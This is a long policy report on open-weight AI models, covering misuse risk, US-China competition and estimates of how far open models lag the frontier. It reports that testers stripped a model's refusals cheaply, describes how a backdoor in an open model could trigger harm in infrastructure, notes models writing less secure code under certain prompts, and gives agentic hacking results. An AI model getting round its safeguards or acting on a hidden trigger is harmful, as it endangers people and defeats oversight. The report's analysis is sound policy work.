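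Anthropic's July post puts biology in the slow group. Amodei worries that capable models could let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for hacking would be far too short to prepare defences in biology, even if open models trailed by the same amount there.

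### What Amodei wants

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) traced his concerns to a belief that AI systems might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. He stated his view of open weights most directly in the July post, after critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban them.

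He said that it had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression, a danger that doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His second concern is misuse and badly behaved models. He thinks that open models may carry more of this risk wherever they come from, but that stopping American businesses from using them would not reduce it, because the people likely to attempt an attack are not legitimate American businesses.

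Amodei called instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. His June essay proposes testing every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Qualified outsiders would test for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

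He therefore holds the argument less firmly than his critics suggest. He accepts that release is permanent, but he wants tests to determine whether a particular open model adds risk, and he mentions research that may make open models safer. If developers could permanently keep a dangerous ability out of an open model, it might match the frontier in everything else and still be safe to publish. The evidence on safeguards, covered in a later section, doesn't yet show that developers can do this.

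His threshold also becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because a model can reach a dangerous level while staying below a fixed limit on computation. To keep catching dangerous models, a rule would need a limit that falls over time or a direct measure of capability.

### Misuse and theft of closed models

Keeping a model closed doesn't stop everyone from getting its dangerous capabilities. The Decoder notes that AI companies can see from their usage data that people are already trying to misuse closed models for attacks. Thieves or insiders may also get hold of the weights. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the first LLaMA model case by case, and within about a week the weights had leaked to the public.

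This reply weakens the contrast between open and closed models but doesn't remove it. The company running a closed model can shut down an abusive account, and a government that steals the model has good reason not to share it. A public leak does have the same effect as an open release, but the risk of one is a reason for developers to guard their weights better rather than to publish them.

### Who gains from restrictions

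Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and face price pressure from Chinese models, so they would gain from limits on open weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics such as David Sacks saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Days later OpenAI signed a letter defending open models with Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies, but Anthropic did not. According to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, Sacks took this as evidence that Anthropic was lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors, which Amodei denied.

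The letter's supporters also have interests. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and that many signatories would like to weaken Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI was privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models even though it had signed the letter.

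None of this is evidence for or against the premises. Seger and her co-authors, most of whom worked at universities and research institutes, made much the same argument in 2023. Commercial interest matters more when outsiders have to rely on a company's own account, for example of how often people try to misuse its models or how dangerous an unreleased model is. Independent testing would help in those cases.

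### Rules that stop at the border

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, and American restrictions don't bind them. If only American developers stopped publishing, an attacker could download a Chinese model instead. Hedlin thinks an American halt would make the world less safe, because Chinese models would spread with weaker protections. He would rather have the American government pay for safer open models and share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

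This objection doesn't refute any of the four premises. If one country's restraint can't keep a dangerous capability from spreading, the capability is still dangerous, and the remedy has to involve more countries. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly note that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-preservation.

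Their hopes depend on governments that don't yet apply such a rule even at home. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, the White House told American companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models.

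## The case that competition with China should decide the question

Chinese developers can go on publishing strong models whatever rules American companies follow. Some people conclude that Washington should worry less about whether open weights are safe and more about whose open weights the world builds on. One camp wants the United States to publish better open models so that developers no longer need Chinese ones, while the other wants to hold Chinese developers back by denying them chips, American customers and the outputs of American models.

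According to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, Senator Tom Cotton called for a ban on Chinese models at government agencies and their contractors, strict controls on chip exports, and support for an American open ecosystem. But these measures can work against each other. Chinese laboratories once built on Meta's Llama, and they could learn just as freely from a strong new American open model, whose developer couldn't stop them by closing their accounts.

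### Stronger American open models

On 24 July 2026, eight days after the launch of Kimi K3, 25 companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. The companies argued that American leadership will depend less on having the best model than on how widely factories, hospitals and small firms use AI. They expected open weights to lower prices and free customers from reliance on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

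The letter's signatories asked the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted legal remedies for unlawful copying of closed models to be narrow, so that ordinary distillation would stay legal. The letter doesn't mention China, although it appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out.

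Many of the letter's signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Dell sells the servers and Hugging Face hosts the files. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which both do, signed later, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and credited Microsoft with organising the letter. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model.

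Nearly 200 startups had sent their own letters on 22 July through the newly formed Little Tech Association. The Next Web reported that they asked President Trump, the commerce secretary and the White House science chief for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open models. These founders want cheap, capable models wherever they come from. An American alternative at the same price might suit them just as well, but banning Chinese models before one was available would raise their costs.

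So far, American open models are a weak alternative to Chinese ones. In August 2026 Kotasthane and colleagues found that those from Meta, Google and Nvidia trailed Chinese models on tests of coding, general intelligence and work as agents. More American models have appeared since the spring, including Amazon's Ergo, Meta's small Muse Glimmer and a model from Thinking Machines Lab. Whether Ergo closes the gap will matter more than the number of releases, because developers have little reason to switch to a weaker model.

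In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer blame the way American companies release models. They argue that American open releases are voluntary one-offs, so developers can't plan around the next one. The leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Yet the same laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they work together against security threats and the copying of their models.

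Gupta and his co-authors would grant the safe harbour only to laboratories that publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations. Any company with servers could then host the models, and competition among hosts would push the price of using them towards the cost of computing, which is how Chinese open models became so cheap.

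The evaluation makes this proposal more careful than a plain call for more open models, but it could also conflict with the release schedule. If a model fails, its developer must either miss the release date or publish a weaker version that may not compete with the Chinese models. The safeguard works only if the evaluators can delay a release that customers have planned for.

Hedlin proposes using public money to support American open-weight laboratories, some of which have struggled to raise capital because investors doubt the returns on a product that anyone can download free. Under an advance market commitment, the government would set performance and safety criteria and promise a payment, which it would make only when a laboratory delivered a model that met them. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also wants agencies that need customised models to favour secure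 American open ones, and suggests that closed laboratories sell distillation rights so that American open-weight developers could legally train on the best closed models' outputs.

A more modest plan before Congress, the proposed Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would direct the commerce secretary to support the adoption and use of American open models. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), the bill's backers, all Republicans, introduced it on 27 August, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill's official purpose mentions adoption and use but not safety, whereas Hedlin and the Manhattan Institute both make safety a condition of support.

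### Holding Chinese developers back

Supporters of restrictions see China as a fast follower that reproduces the leader's advances soon afterwards at lower cost. Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told the House Select Committee on China in April that Chinese firms lacked capital, talent and semiconductors and increasingly competed by illegitimate means. If he is right, the United States can slow them by cutting off what they take or buy from it. PolicySoup's *S. 5252* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key features of closed American models.

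Limits on chips and distillation could improve safety whoever wins the race. They make it harder to build a strong model, so Chinese developers could take longer to match the frontier. If those developers publish most of the strongest open models, the delay would give defenders everywhere more time to adapt before open models reach the same capabilities.

Limiting market access probably would not help. American companies can download open weights for free, so banning their use would cut little of the developer's revenue. A ban also would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to care whether the download is legal.

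### The House investigation

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the fullest official case against American reliance on Chinese models on 20 November 2026, after spending seven months examining why American companies use them. The two Republican chairmen compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

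The committees studied three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.
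- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base.

Spending figures are a poor measure of use, partly because some users, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, had paid Chinese developers nothing. Other measures suggest that use is growing quickly. The committees reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading public library over the preceding year. The share reported for the year to August 2025 was 17.1%, though the two counts may use different methods. Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, a law and national security publication, uses OpenRouter data to show that 60% of American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. The committees found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much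 per token through an API as Chinese ones. They also cited a ranking in which the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon published Ergo 11 days after the committees reported, so the ranking doesn't include it.

The committees made 12 recommendations, which draw on both camps. They proposed a national open-weight initiative, with public computing power, shared testing, government purchases and lawful access to American frontier models for training. The last of these resembles Hedlin's distillation rights, and Uren joked that it would horrify lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic. The recommendations would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Companies would disclose where their models came from in an "AI bill of materials", which lists a product's AI components.

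There is much less evidence that Chinese models have harmed American companies than that American companies use them. The chairmen announced the investigation in April in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), claiming that the two companies' decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". Published accounts of the case studies describe no breach, leak or sabotage at any of the three companies. The committees accepted that hosting the models on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go straight to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A classified annex may contain more evidence of harm.

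Uren called the committees' account of specific risks "a bit handwavy". When they warned that ordinary evaluations might miss dangerous behaviour in Chinese models, he replied that this was presumably true of any AI system. He was reassured that DoorDash treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. The committees do cite one specific finding, from independent researchers, that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. That matters for a coding tool, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the flaw or exploited it.

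The most serious examples in the chairmen's foreword involve attackers. The newest open model from Z.ai could reportedly build complete hacking attacks at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. Testers cut the Z.ai model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. In South Korea, someone used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large financial institutions. A ban on Qwen at Airbnb or DoorDash would not have prevented any of this. These examples support the case against releasing dangerous weights at all, and they support it equally whether the weights are Chinese or American.

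### Displacing a dangerous model or adding another

The strongest reason to think that more American open models would make the world safer comes from Hedlin, who argues that they could draw businesses away from Chinese models with weaker safeguards. Closed American models can't win over businesses that choose open ones for their price and flexibility, but a good open one could. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, and he thinks its researchers are best placed to remove dangerous abilities from open models and to build protections that users can't easily strip out.

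How much displacing Chinese models would reduce the risk depends on how the catastrophe would happen. Accidents depend largely on which models ordinary users run. In an invented example, 10,000 companies use a Chinese model as an agent, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of a serious accident, so there is one accident a year on average. If half of them switch to an American model with a fifth of that risk, the average falls to 0.6. Displacement would help in any similar case where the American model is safer.

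An attacker can choose any model ever published, and a new release adds to those options without removing any. The new model changes little for the attacker unless it is better for their purpose than the best existing open model. In that case it helps them, even if every legitimate business has switched to it for good reasons.

For Hedlin's plan to draw users away from Chinese models, an American model must be about as good or better at ordinary work, but much of the skill that makes a model good at programming also helps with hacking. The plan therefore reduces the risk of misuse only if developers can remove the dangerous capabilities and attackers can't restore them. Without such protections, an American open model that beat the Chinese ones would let anyone download a more capable model than they can now.

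If American models displaced Chinese ones abroad, Chinese developers might also publish less in future. But Moonshot's founder said that laggards are the ones who give their models away, and a Chinese firm that lost ground to an American one might publish more to win its users back. The safest way to influence Chinese releases may be for Americans to share the protections they invent, if Chinese developers would adopt them.

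Hedlin also argues that if the United States proposed limits on open models but had none strong enough to be covered, China could see the proposal as an attempt to cripple Chinese industry. If both countries had strong open models, they would be making comparable concessions. This is plausible, but a larger American open-weight industry would also have more to lose from such limits and more money to lobby against them.

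### Dependence on a rival's models

In the competition argument, dependence on Chinese models is also a danger in itself, partly for commercial reasons. The chairmen note that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and they repeat reports that Beijing may limit foreign access. A company with a cheap supplier could later face higher prices or lose its supply.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker here because published weights can't be recalled. That permanence worries people concerned about misuse, but it protects the customer. If Beijing cut off access, Airbnb could keep running the copies of Qwen it already has, though it would lose future versions and would have to find another model as its copies became outdated. DoorDash's estimates suggest that switching would be slow in a few places and quick in most. The chairmen are right that a renamed and modified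 model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, but it is easier to replace once found.

Political dependence may be more serious for countries without leading laboratories of their own. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen, and so is a model from the Japanese laboratory Abeja that Japan's government helped to fund. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based organisation that could spread Chinese models further. A government that relies on the next Chinese release may hesitate to offend Beijing. This is a real loss of independence, but it is far from a catastrophe.

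Sabotage could make dependence catastrophic. Cotton warns that open Chinese models may contain backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, and that audits offer limited assurance. To cause a disaster, a backdoor would have to survive any further training by the customer. The model would also have to control something like a power grid, or write code that ended up there. And the attacker would need a way to deliver the trigger, perhaps to many sites at once. An agent that runs a water plant might meet these conditions, but a support assistant at Airbnb falls far short of them.

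The committees' proposal to keep Chinese models out of high-risk infrastructure functions addresses this danger. Their wider ban on federal use is harder to justify on that basis, since much government work involves no such control. Part of the reasoning behind an earlier federal exclusion of DeepSeek doesn't apply to downloaded weights. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that the homeland security secretary cited the storage of user data on servers in China, which is a reason to avoid DeepSeek's own service.

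## How far behind open models are

The arguments about timing all depend on the length of the lag. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to eight months, and much of the variation comes from how people measure the lag and which tests they use.

### Counting months and counting points

An open model's lag is the number of months between its release and that of the first closed model to match or beat its release-day score. On the website *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb calculates this lag using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level in March, so the lag was 3.4 months. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, which was 9 points higher than GLM-5.2.

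The lag measures how long a capability took to pass from closed models to open ones, while the point gap measures how much better the best closed model is today. If a closed developer released a far stronger model tomorrow, the point gap would widen at once, but GLM-5.2's lag would stay at 3.4 months because GPT-5.4's release date wouldn't change. The lag would grow later only if open developers took unusually long to match the new model. Past lags predict when open models will match the newest closed one only if open developers keep catching up at the same pace.

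### Why eight points can equal four months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that between January and late May 2026, the best open model trailed the frontier by an average of 4 months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The months and points seem inconsistent, because Epoch reports elsewhere that the frontier rises by 14 to 15 points a year, and at that rate 8 points should take 6.4 to 6.9 months.

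This is because the two averages treat uncertainty differently. To measure the time lag, the researchers took the best open model on each day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They re-estimated every score many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. An open model can therefore count as having caught up with a closed model that is probably better. The point gap is the difference between the two scores, with no allowance for uncertainty.

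When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. That is close to the lag implied by the point gap, and the remaining difference is well within the gap's uncertainty. Frontier scores also rise in jumps, so the same point gap can correspond to different numbers of months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, shows the difference. The first closed model in Epoch's table to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so by the strict rule K2.6 was five months behind. If the resampling couldn't separate K2.6 from GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 in December, the count would instead start in early February, just before the next closed models raised the frontier, and the lag would be two and a half months. The point gap was 6.1 on release day and grew to 7.8 three days later, when OpenAI released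 GPT-5.5 Pro, although K2.6 was only three days further behind in time.

Six months is thus the better figure to set beside the point gap, and four is a generous one for open models.

For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had reported an average lag of 3 months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

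The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The interval around the earlier estimate includes four months, and the researchers changed their method from averaging over score levels to averaging over days. The scores were also re-estimated. Kimi K2, from July 2025, had an ECI of 134.8 in the first edition and 140.6 in the second, while GPT-5's best score stayed at 150, so re-estimation alone cut the gap between them from 15 points to 9.

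### The lag in hacking

The range of 4 to 7 months used earlier in this report comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones that need ten years' experience. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

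AISI also ran each model ten times through a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or just couldn't sustain a long plan. But real attacks are long, so this longer lag may matter more to defenders.

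The models in AISI's comparison all predate April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match them. An early indication comes from ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, on which NIST reported a score of 32% for Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 had scored 41% and Mythos Preview 57% in the American government's tests of GLM-5.2. More than three months after those two models appeared, the best open model tested hadn't matched either score.

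Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives a later and slightly longer estimate of the lag in hacking, 6 to 7 months as of 16 October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Sources disagree about whether any open model has caught up with Mythos Preview. The two House committees repeated a report that Z.ai's newest model roughly matched it at building complete attacks. But in December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still predicted that a Chinese model as good as Mythos would arrive "within months".

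### CAISI's private tests

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that evaluates AI models for the American government. In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about 8 months behind the frontier. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and committed to the set before seeing results.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by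 about 14, so on tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results had made the model look much stronger. The lag for V4 Pro depends heavily on who chose the tests:

| Tests | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, as compared by yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
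| Short hacking tasks run by AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network run by AISI | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| Mixed public and private tests run by CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

Part of the spread is real, because a model can be better at mathematics than at hacking. But the gap also seems to depend on whether the test is public. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test CAISI built of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 60%.

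CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In hacking it was similar to Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the four-month lag that AISI found on short tasks.

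In general ability, open models are two to four months behind on public tests or under a lenient rule. Six to eight months is a safer estimate for work their developers haven't seen. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relied on outside data, put the gap at four to eight months.

### Two different gaps

CAISI's estimates compare Chinese models with American ones. NIST says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. Epoch AI's averages compare open models with the best model of any kind. The two methods often give similar results because the strongest Chinese models are usually open. For example, the open Kimi K2.6 outscored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max in Epoch AI's May table, so the best open model was also the best Chinese one.

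The gap between open and closed models matters more for misuse than the gap between the US and China, which matters more for arguments about a race. Either gap can narrow without the other. Until late 2024 the leading open model was often Meta's Llama, so the open-closed gap was largely between American companies. If a Chinese laboratory kept its best model closed, China could get closer to the frontier while open models did not. An American open model that beat the Chinese ones would narrow the open-closed gap without bringing China closer.

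80,000 Hours, a non-profit best known for career advice, puts the US-China gap at about six and a half months across dozens of tests. That fits the "six to nine months" it quotes from David Sacks. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have shown Chinese models behind throughout the past year, while commentators have kept describing China as about to catch up. Qian thinks these commentators confuse frontier capability with other supposed advantages.

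### What the estimates leave out

Closed developers don't release everything they have, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, so it warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Counting from the end of training would nearly double a four-month lag. That time helps defenders only if the developer tells them what is coming, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

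Developers can also train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public benchmark. Closed laboratories do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open ones do it more aggressively, which would explain why open models do worse on private tests. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 beat it on their own set of benchmarks.

Open models are weaker on unfamiliar tasks. WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems that require a model to think about the data. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models had still not matched OpenAI's o1 on it after 11 months. On more conventional reasoning tests, Cloutier and colleagues found that an updated DeepSeek R1 had closed the initial gap after eight and a half months. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about 7 months on questions about photographs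 of half-built IKEA furniture, a task few developers are likely to have trained for.

Some biases make open models look worse than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested, so it probably underestimated them slightly. New open releases may also have too few results for an ECI score. Epoch AI thought in October 2025 that its latest gap looked too large for this reason.

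The usual estimate of the lag assumes access to data-centre hardware. For example, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's most powerful server chips. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match the frontier. Paying to run a larger model on someone else's hardware narrows the difference. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's prices and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

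### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. They conclude that this time has halved with every era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, released in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

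The finding depends on which model starts an era. In the paper's own tests, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was better than Opus 4.5, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2. If the last era starts with GPT-5.2, the time open models took to catch up fell from 8.5 months to 6, well short of halving. Three eras are also too few to establish a regular trend.

Still, AISI's hacking tests also suggest that the gap has narrowed, since earlier open models, released between January and September 2025, had trailed by 6 to 10 months. The evidence for narrowing is fairly good up to mid-2026.

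Since then the signs have been mixed. By mid-September newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. That gap of 18 points is double the 9 points between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June. The doubling overstates the change, because Artificial Analysis had since revised its methods in ways that put Chinese models somewhat further behind.

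Tom's Hardware also cites Mozilla's September estimate that open models were three to six months behind, and suggests that Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and nobody can measure the lag behind the autumn's American models until an open model matches them.

### Computing power and better methods

A laboratory can reach a given level of capability by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently. Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5.

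Better methods make up for much of the shortfall in training computation. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used about a fifth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 but scored about 20 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

But a follower that only waited for training to need less computation would catch up slowly. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given score to a third every year. A follower with 1/k of the leader's computation would then need ln k / ln 3 years to catch up, or 2.2 years when k is 11. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months. The threefold rate is an assumption and K2.5's score may overstate its ability, but those uncertainties are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

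One likely reason is that a follower avoids many of the leader's failed experiments, which estimates of the final training run don't include. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it showed every other laboratory that a model could gain a great deal from reasoning at length before answering. Cloutier and colleagues describe how rivals work out what the leader did, reproduce it and close the gap until the next breakthrough.

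Chips still matter because experiments and large training runs both need them. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed its releases because it lacks advanced chips, after the US government tightened the rules on renting them through data centres elsewhere in Asia.

### How much distillation helps

Distillation is the most disputed cause of the short lag. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it in February 2026. On 8 September, according to The Korea Times, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction. They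 added that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, though Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using Claude's outputs. Evidence that a laboratory distilled a rival's model doesn't establish how much this helped, because even a laboratory that did so on a large scale could owe most of its progress to its own work.

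The copying Anthropic alleged involved 16 million exchanges. If they averaged 5,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they would total 80 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion, more than 200 times as many, so the exchanges could not have replaced that basic training. They would have been more useful in the later stages, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write software and use tools, and needs far fewer but much better examples. Recent closed models have also pulled ahead in those skills.

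A developer can distill only what it can get the teacher model to produce. Distillation should therefore be less help in matching models that a company withholds from the public, or skills that its safeguards block. This may be one reason Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than expected from its general rank. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation, but a lack of training on hacking would also fit the results.

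In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware also cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek is struggling because closed models' reasoning is hidden. If distillation had been saving Chinese laboratories several months, their lag should now grow. But Washington restricted their access to rented chips in the same autumn, so either change could explain a longer lag in 2027. A better test would compare laboratories that lost access to American models but kept their chips with laboratories that lost both. Until someone runs that test, no published estimate of how many months distillation saves deserves much confidence.

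## What a lagging open model adds to misuse and loss of control

An open model that trails the frontier by six months may still be the best tool available to some attackers. Official tests and documented attacks now show in some detail how much such a model helps with hacking. The main public evidence on biological weapons comes from 2025 models, and the most serious loss-of-control incident so far involved closed models.

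### How well open models hack

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) recounts that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small company network. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. By then, NIST had reported that K3 finished the same exercise in one of ten attempts. So by late July, anyone could download a model with an ability that no model had shown before April.

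K3 was still much weaker than the leading American models of July:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Score for turning known flaws into attacks | 32% | 76.2% |
| Tasks in which the attack could run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

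The 76.2% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the other figures come from NIST. K3 did not match April's closed models at building attacks either, but it did better than June's best open model, GLM-5.2, which scored 24% and reached step 11 on average.

These samples are small, so one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who can keep trying has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. On a real network, each failed attempt might alert someone, whereas The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route through. NIST concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directs it and gives it initial access.

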